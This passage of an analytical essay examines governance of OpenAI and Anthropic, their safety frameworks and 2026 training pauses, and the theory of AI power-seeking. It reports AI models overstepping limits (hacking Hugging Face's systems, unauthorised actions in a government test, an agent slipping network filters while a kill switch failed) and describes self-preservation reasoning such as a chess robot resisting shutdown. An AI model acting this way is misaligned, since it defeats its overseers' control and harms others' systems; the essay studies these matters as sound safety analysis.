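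The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed him because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

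Toner gave a different account on a podcast two months later. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, based largely on material from Murati. Toner and Sutskever both voted for the dismissal and have reason to defend it, and the new board had reason to support the chief executive it had inherited. Even so, if the board lost trust in Altman partly because of what he had told it about safety, it is hard to believe that safety had nothing to do with the dispute.

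### A charity that owns shares

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to challenge the plan. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control, and it completed the conversion that October.

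The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. OpenAI removed the cap on profits. The foundation also holds Class N shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors, so it could keep control even if it sold its ordinary shares. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. OpenAI agreed to these conditions with the attorneys general, and they are stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the mission against profit.

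The foundation may be reluctant to use these powers. When the deal closed, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. The foundation also planned to fund its charitable work with its shares in the company, then worth about $130 billion, so it would lose money if it slowed the company down. Under the old arrangement, the charity also stood to gain from profits, but only after investors had reached their caps.

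Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its original purpose in court. He sued in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed another in federal court in August. He argued that OpenAI had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. In January 2026 she ruled that the main claims should go to a jury.

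OpenAI's reply was partly about Musk himself. He owned a competitor, xAI, and a month before the judge's refusal he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the bid. A rival has the money and a commercial reason to bring such a case, while an attorney general has no commercial interest in it but has many other things to do. Whatever his motives, Musk's lawsuit revealed information that neither a charity's tax return nor WilmerHale's summary had contained, including Sutskever's testimony about the memo.

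The lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A company that files this way can keep its prospectus private until shortly before the sale. CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, to make OpenAI disclose all the risks of its structure, and that California's attorney general is investigating the company. In its letter, the coalition warns investors that a charity might put its mission ahead of them, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

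A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. The foundation's powers therefore depend partly on how willing future attorneys general are to refuse a very large local employer.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to make its overseers financially independent of the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic introduced this power in stages, as it reached certain dates and funding targets.

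Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily business, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. This seems to conflict with the *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which says the trust can block important decisions. A third account may reconcile the two. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to vote against the action, or replace them if they refused.

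The trust has not always had a board majority in practice. Before Anthropic went public, the trust could appoint directors to four of the board's seven seats. It had all four filled only between April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and May, when another of its directors resigned. The seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by appointing someone, so the vacancy may reflect their sense of urgency more than the trust's design.

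It is also unclear how securely the trust holds its power. The lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They said Anthropic considered the trust "a kind of modest experiment". The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private, and loops found no stockholder override in the company's charter, which suggests that the override's terms were in the private agreement.

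### Two per cent of the money and half of the votes

Anthropic's public offering gave its seven co-founders a great deal of power. A company they own holds one Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

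Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, the seven founders together own roughly 10%, and would own about 2% after the donations while keeping a majority of the votes. Their claim on the company's profits would be small, but each founder's remaining shares would be worth about $4 billion at the offer price of $83, so it is hard to guess how much the share price would influence them.

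Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned class as a tie-breaker. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved at least partly from investors to the people whose work the trust is supposed to oversee. Anthropic's staff might be able to vote instead of threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff had to do in 2023. They could also refuse to side with the founders, so they would have a check on both the founders and the trust.

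Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They would probably recognise a conflict of interest or a financial scandal, but to tell whether a model was too dangerous to release, they would depend on their advisers and on what Anthropic told them.

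Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nomination and governance committee. Once the founders' share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow down both hostile takeovers and shareholders' efforts to correct a board that has gone wrong.

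### What the prospectus tells investors

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. It also warns that holders of the shares on sale generally can't change the result of any vote. Such warnings protect the company in court, because an investor who bought shares after reading them can't easily complain later that the mission reduced profits. This gives the directors some freedom to put safety first, but doesn't require them to.

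Mowshowitz found that Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This reassuring tone is weak evidence that the company doesn't expect to give up much profit, because a company that did would have good legal reasons to warn investors clearly. The tone could also be ordinary salesmanship, since investors don't like to hear that a company may put its principles ahead of profit.

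A prospectus is also written for investors rather than for everyone else a company affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to the public. The public benefit report could serve this purpose if the law required companies to publish it and have someone check it. Currently, Anthropic can largely decide how to measure its own benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar interviewed by ABC News, expects the real test to come when providing that benefit becomes costly.

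Votes may matter less in such a test than control of what the company needs to keep operating. Anthropic's business partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly hold shares without votes. But Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, and Broadcom supplies equipment and offers to help finance it. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of shares in November. In 2023 Microsoft influenced OpenAI's future without having a vote. Anthropic has several large suppliers, so each has less power over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI, but a trust with one share can't replace any of them.

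### Was OpenAI incorrigible?

Casper listed the reversal of Altman's dismissal among the ways AI companies resemble misaligned AI. A corrigible system lets its overseers correct it even when its own reasoning implies that they are wrong, and a model that got the people trying to switch it off replaced would be considered unsafe. OpenAI wasn't corrigible, because people inside the company helped to reverse its legal overseers' decision and to remove three of the four who had made it.

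The weakness in the design was that the directors could dismiss Altman but depended on him and his supporters for the staff, money and computing power that made the company worth overseeing. Safety researchers have the same worry about an AI that people rely on too heavily to turn off. Before November 2023, OpenAI could point to its board as a check on the pursuit of profit. Afterwards, it was clear that the board could order the company to stop, but couldn't keep it running under another leader.

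Yet the staff were people making up their own minds, and each had a legal right to resign. They could also have been right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a machine should let a person switch it off in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and the same kind of reasoning applies to employees. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Suppose instead that an overseer decides, and judges the plan correctly with probability *q*, whether it is good or bad. Deferring to the overseer is then worth

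8*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 4,

which is more than 4 only if *q* is above two thirds. Somebody who cared only about the mission should therefore defer to a board that is right three quarters of the time and resist one that is right half the time.

OpenAI's directors gave their staff very little reason to put *q* above two thirds. They accused Altman of a serious fault without describing it, changed interim chief executives within three days, and then lost the support of a fellow director. If the directors were wrong, the staff's revolt was a useful check on four people whom nobody else could remove.

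The 80% in this calculation is the staff's own estimate of the plan, and people who are about to sell shares, or who admire the chief executive, may put it too high. If the true chance of a good outcome were 50%, going ahead would be worth −5, while deferring even to a board that was right half the time would be worth −2.5. Correction matters most when people's judgement is faulty, but then they are also likely to misjudge whether to accept it. This is a large part of the argument for making AI systems corrigible while nobody can verify their judgement. Others can at least question employees, examine their financial interests and read their testimony later.

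The events of November 2023 are good evidence that OpenAI's board couldn't enforce an unpopular decision, but much weaker evidence that the company had a misaligned objective, because nobody outside the company has established that the board's decision was right.

### Correctable by whom

In discussions of corrigibility, an AI's overseer is usually its developer, but people disagree about who should oversee a company. A board is close enough to see problems early, and its members can spend time on them. But the directors of a charity and the trustees of Anthropic choose their own successors, so nobody outside can easily correct them if their judgement is poor. OpenAI's old board shows the opposite danger, that a handful of directors may lack the standing to uphold a correct decision.

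Shareholders can replace a failing management, and they lose money if a disaster ruins the company. But they don't bear the harm to everyone else, which is why the founders of these companies limited shareholders' power. Giving control to founders instead solves that problem only if the founders stay committed to the mission and have good judgement. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta, but few people think this makes the company safer.

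The state has a better claim to act for the public, and it can bind every company at once. In OpenAI's case, two attorneys general obtained stronger safety conditions than the company's own board had proposed in 2024. But governments also have their own uses for AI. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A perfectly corrigible company would have complied, but many people who want AI companies to accept more public control were glad that Anthropic refused.

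The public can vote for governments and stop buying products, but it can't remove a company's directors. In 2025, customer demands led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, a more flattering model than its replacement, but this probably didn't make anyone safer.

No single overseer seems trustworthy enough for a company to obey in everything. It would be more reasonable to divide powers over different decisions among several overseers, for example a board that can stop a release, courts that can review how it used that power, and laws that neither the board nor the founders can waive. It is easier to trust a fallible board to stop a release than to choose a chief executive, because a mistaken delay usually costs money and can be reversed. That cost still grows each week that a rival's model is on sale, so a board that can delay only its own company's model will find the power hardest to use when the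 race is close.

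## Safety commitments under competitive pressure

People who doubt they will stop at the right moment can decide in advance when to stop and announce the decision. AI companies do this by publishing a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The company keeps the old versions online with a list of changes, so outsiders can see how each promise changed as it became harder to keep.

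### The promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) ranked models by "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed the security measures it would need before training a level 3 model and the further safeguards it would need before releasing one. If Anthropic became able to build such a model before these protections were ready, it said it would pause training or delay the release.

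Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which is adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to raise an alarm while the model still needed six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. A model that came just short of triggering the alarm in one test would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous.

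Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

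### Exceptions for careless rivals

In the first version, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. Under the new footnote, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. In return, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,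 an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This clause was narrower than Anthropic's because it applied only after a rival had released a system. Google DeepMind had given itself more discretion two months earlier. It said that its use of the measures in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, so it could do less without a specific triggering event.

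Under any of these clauses, one careless company can lower the standards of all the others. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits the damage, but it requires little if the rival has almost none.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

When its safeguards became too expensive, Anthropic could have used its exception, but on 24 February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind.

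Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most for AI that could automate most AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states and the company's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research unconventional security methods, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. Most of this plan is work that might or might not achieve the outcome it recommends.

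Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Another promise applies whatever Anthropic's own models can do. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development to do so.

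None of these promises requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The promise for a company in the lead resembles the strategy of Fudenberg and Koh's leader, which waits for its rival to catch up. The promise to match careful competitors is weaker than it looks, because two companies could both keep it without being careful, each waiting for evidence that the other was careful first.

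Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.4, issued in July and still current in early December, keeps that wording, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

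### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

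Anthropic is probably more worried about losing its position to competitors during a pause than about running out of cash. It promised in 2023 that it would be able to afford a pause, and after going public in November it still could.

Gan's model of the race gives some reason to doubt the argument for staying in it. In the model, a race between two companies is less dangerous than a race between three, so a company that dropped out might make the world safer even though it lost its influence. But the companies in the model are all equally careful, and Anthropic would say that the company dropping out would be the most careful one. The model can't show whether losing that company would cancel the gain from having fewer competitors. A company would also lose far less influence by pausing for a few months than by dropping out entirely.

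Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the rewrite. It had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time its models became really dangerous, but politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, the strictest level of protection against theft, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, isn't currently possible and would probably need help from intelligence agencies.

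### A reason not to find danger

Anthropic also had an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could require very costly safeguards or a pause. This gave the company a reason to postpone testing or to argue about what counted as reaching the threshold.

Ambiguous test results make it easier for companies to weaken their safety commitments. Anthropic's models became good enough at biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that Anthropic had stronger models by the time the results came in.

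In such doubtful cases, Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards. It did so in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 protections, which is evidence that competitive pressure didn't always determine its decisions. Those protections were not very burdensome, though, and Anthropic narrowed them the same month so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that a would-be terrorist was more likely to trick a model than to obtain a stolen one. The argument is reasonable, but relaxing a standard just as it takes effect raises suspicion.

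The rewrite reduced the incentive but didn't remove it. Declaring a model "highly capable" no longer forces a pause, but it can still require an outside review and trigger the promises to delay that depend on competitors. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July version, the pace of AI progress must double, automated research must plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration, so AI that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't qualify.

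METR's October estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled is very close to this threshold, but so uncertain that the company could argue either way. The new definition has therefore not removed the ambiguity, and the company that would bear the consequences still decides whether it has reached the threshold.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but later came to see it more favourably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in exchange.

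In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff can use and explains why it decided to continue. It also publishes a Roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met one goal, an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Williams and Freund value this openness but note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, for example by setting a minimum budget for safety work.

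They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused under the old policy anyway, and they preferred honesty to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. By November, Amodei had outlined legislation and joined other companies' leaders in calling for a slower pace, which partly answers this criticism.

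### Frameworks that spread and training that stopped

Competition has also spread some forms of restraint. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic was the first, and the eleven that followed include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight of the twenty companies that had agreed to publish a framework had not yet done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks when they wrote rules for AI companies, so a voluntary promise had helped to create legal duties before it weakened.

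In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work.

| Pause | What triggered it | What stopped | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | In a July test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company; its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking | Some training, for two weeks; OpenAI also slowed Astra's release | Two weeks of that training; new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% |
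| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | The lost training time; about 150 product engineers moved to security work from April |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research agent got round limits on its internet access | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | Eleven days of work and an abandoned training run |
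| Anthropic, November | Its filters against misuse were not good enough for a stronger model | Public release, for at least six weeks, and some use by staff | Delayed sales |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two summer pauses, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cost of the monitoring. The August pause is partly a success for OpenAI's framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "critical" capabilities needed safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached it. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, although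 its 2025 clause might have let it argue for doing less if a rival had released something comparable.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The next month it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. That would be stricter than testing only before release, since a model can do damage during training. But OpenAI called a complete safety case an aspiration, and its own guidelines were still preliminary.

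In the September incident, an agent looking for information failed to reach a search engine directly, then found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the July breach, but still abandoned the training run, in which the rewards already penalised such escapes, and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

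ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running throughout the September pause, so it cost the company little or no immediate revenue. OpenAI said in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that the pause hurt it competitively, but gave no figure there. In Gan's calibration, a company that delays alone by a month loses about 2.75% of its expected value, so eleven days would cost about 1%. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is roughly $12 billion. This only indicates the possible scale, because Gan chose the numbers for the contest instead of measuring them.

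Anthropic's November delay of its latest frontier model directly affects its products. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if its safeguards aren't satisfactory by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company only sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing.

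### Pauses without promises

These pauses count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. They don't show that companies keep earlier promises to be careful, because companies decided on most of the pauses after something had gone wrong. Mowshowitz drew this distinction in April, writing that he had more hope for a company taking a stand now than for one promising to take a stand later. He also said he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, a condition that six weeks may or may not meet.

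The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and an AI that breaks into other companies' systems is bad publicity. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Such motives don't make the pauses less useful, but they suggest that companies will be less willing to stop for a danger that has not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

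Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. A predictable pause is also more useful to competitors because they can factor it into their own plans. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company slows down partly because it expects its rival to do so.

### What METR found behind the redactions

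Risk Reports were meant to make up for the missing promise, so it matters whether outsiders can trust them. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. It also admitted that it had become less confident about an unreleased model that its staff already used heavily, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure the improvement.

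METR reviewed the claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

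The agreement that the risk is "low" is less favorable to Anthropic than it seems. If limited capability keeps the risk low, there is less reason for reassurance with each stronger model, and Anthropic's models are improving fast. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

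### Deceptive alignment and broken promises

Casper compared the companies that give assurances about safety to an AI that pretends to be aligned in order to pass its tests. A broken promise alone does not establish deceptive alignment, which requires that the company already had another objective when it made the promise.

Outsiders learn almost nothing about a company's sincerity when it keeps an easy promise, since an insincere company would keep it too. Even a broken promise is weak evidence of insincerity when competition is intense. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that under heavy pressure a sincere company would break a hard promise 50% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. If the company breaks its promise, the probability that it is insincere rises only from 50% to 64%. If it keeps the promise, the probability that it is sincere rises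 to 83%. But if bad publicity would have led an insincere company to keep the promise 40% of the time, that figure falls to 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a pause after a public scandal is less reassuring than one that nobody demanded.

The evidence from inside Anthropic is mixed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic dismissing a critic who said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger maintains that he meant only that the policy's lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, accepts that staff made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were and calls this poor judgement. None of this shows that Anthropic's leaders intended from the start to break the promise.

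Four explanations are easy to confuse here:

- **A lie** is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. For the pause commitment, this would require evidence that the people responsible already knew in 2023 that they would not pause, and no such evidence is public.
- **An overconfident promise** fits the record best. Anthropic expected clearer tests and more help from governments, and Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, admits that "We misjudged what the environment would look like". Competitors who might not slow down were foreseeable in 2023, however, since the first policy already warned of a race to the bottom.
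- **An openly revised policy** describes the change of February 2026. Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons before the old policy had forced a pause. This is better than breaking the promise quietly, but it doesn't return what Anthropic gained from the promise in the meantime, such as recruits who might otherwise have worked elsewhere.
- **A selective disclosure** leaves a false impression by omitting something. The record supports this to some extent.

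Thomas recalls that early discussions of something like version 3.0 were widely open to staff in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. People deciding whether to trust the policy would have wanted to know that its replacement was under discussion. The delay in telling them doesn't prove concealment, because companies discuss many changes they never make, and the board approved this one only shortly before the announcement.

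METR's findings are firmer evidence of selective disclosure, because the withheld examples changed an expert reader's opinion of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as security. It also showed them to METR and let METR publish its criticism, which a company intent on deceiving its overseers would be unlikely to do. OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors too. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations, which could make selective disclosure harder if they can publish what they find.

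In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. About two weeks later, it announced that it had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents of late July. If that pause had already begun by mid-August, the earlier statement gave readers an incomplete picture, even if it was accurate.

### Rewriting one's own limits

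Casper's last comparison was with an AI that modifies itself to get around its constraints, and his example was OpenAI's quiet removal of a ban on military contracts. Anthropic's rewrite also removed a limit when it was likely to become a burden, but Anthropic had the authority to do so. An AI that edits its own limits takes a power that belongs to its overseers, whereas Anthropic's policy had said from the start that the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company therefore didn't subvert the constraint, but the constraint was weak because the company could remove it.

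A limit that a company can rewrite restrains it only if doing so has serious consequences. Mowshowitz points out that much of the deterrent is public anger, and critics have to be careful how they direct it. If they forgive every revision that a company discloses, companies will find the next promise easy to abandon. But if they punish a company that admits to a change more harshly than one that never promised anything, companies will learn to promise less or to hide their changes.

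The law can make some promises harder to abandon. California now requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks require, so a court could punish Anthropic for breaking a binding commitment but could not require it to commit to a pause.

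## Do AI companies seek power whatever their stated goals?

A company that sets its own limits can drop any that interfere with its goals, so those goals matter a lot. Casper listed power-seeking among the ways AI companies resemble misaligned AI, but pointed mostly to fundraising, lobbying and secrecy, which are common in any competitive industry. A stronger claim is that a leading AI company will seek power whatever its founders intended. It draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, which researchers developed for machines.

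### From useful to catastrophic

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to develop the same few "drives" unless their designers took care to prevent it. One of his examples was a robot that plays chess. Although chess has nothing to do with power, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and a reason to acquire more computers, because more computing power helps it find better moves. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would play less chess if it no longer cared about the game.

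The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in general terms in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources because these help with so many final goals.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

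Power is useful to an AI company, and most companies pursue some of it, but neither fact shows that a company would sacrifice everything else it values to get more.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues formulated the argument mathematically, and Thorstad presents a slightly simplified version. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, per step. A policy specifies an action for each state, and the optimal policy yields the largest total of discounted rewards.

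The power of a state *s* measures how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the optimal policy starting from *s*, and E is the average. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because power concerns only what the agent can still achieve. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

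Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two states, between which it can move freely. The off state and the two room states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the agent is so patient that only the state it settles in matters. Of the six possible ways to assign the rewards, switching off is best in the two that give the off state 2, and entering the room is best in the other four. Power here is the best reward the agent can reach, averaged over the six assignments, which is 5/3 for the room and 1 for the off state. If the room had nine states, switching off would be best in only a tenth of the assignments.

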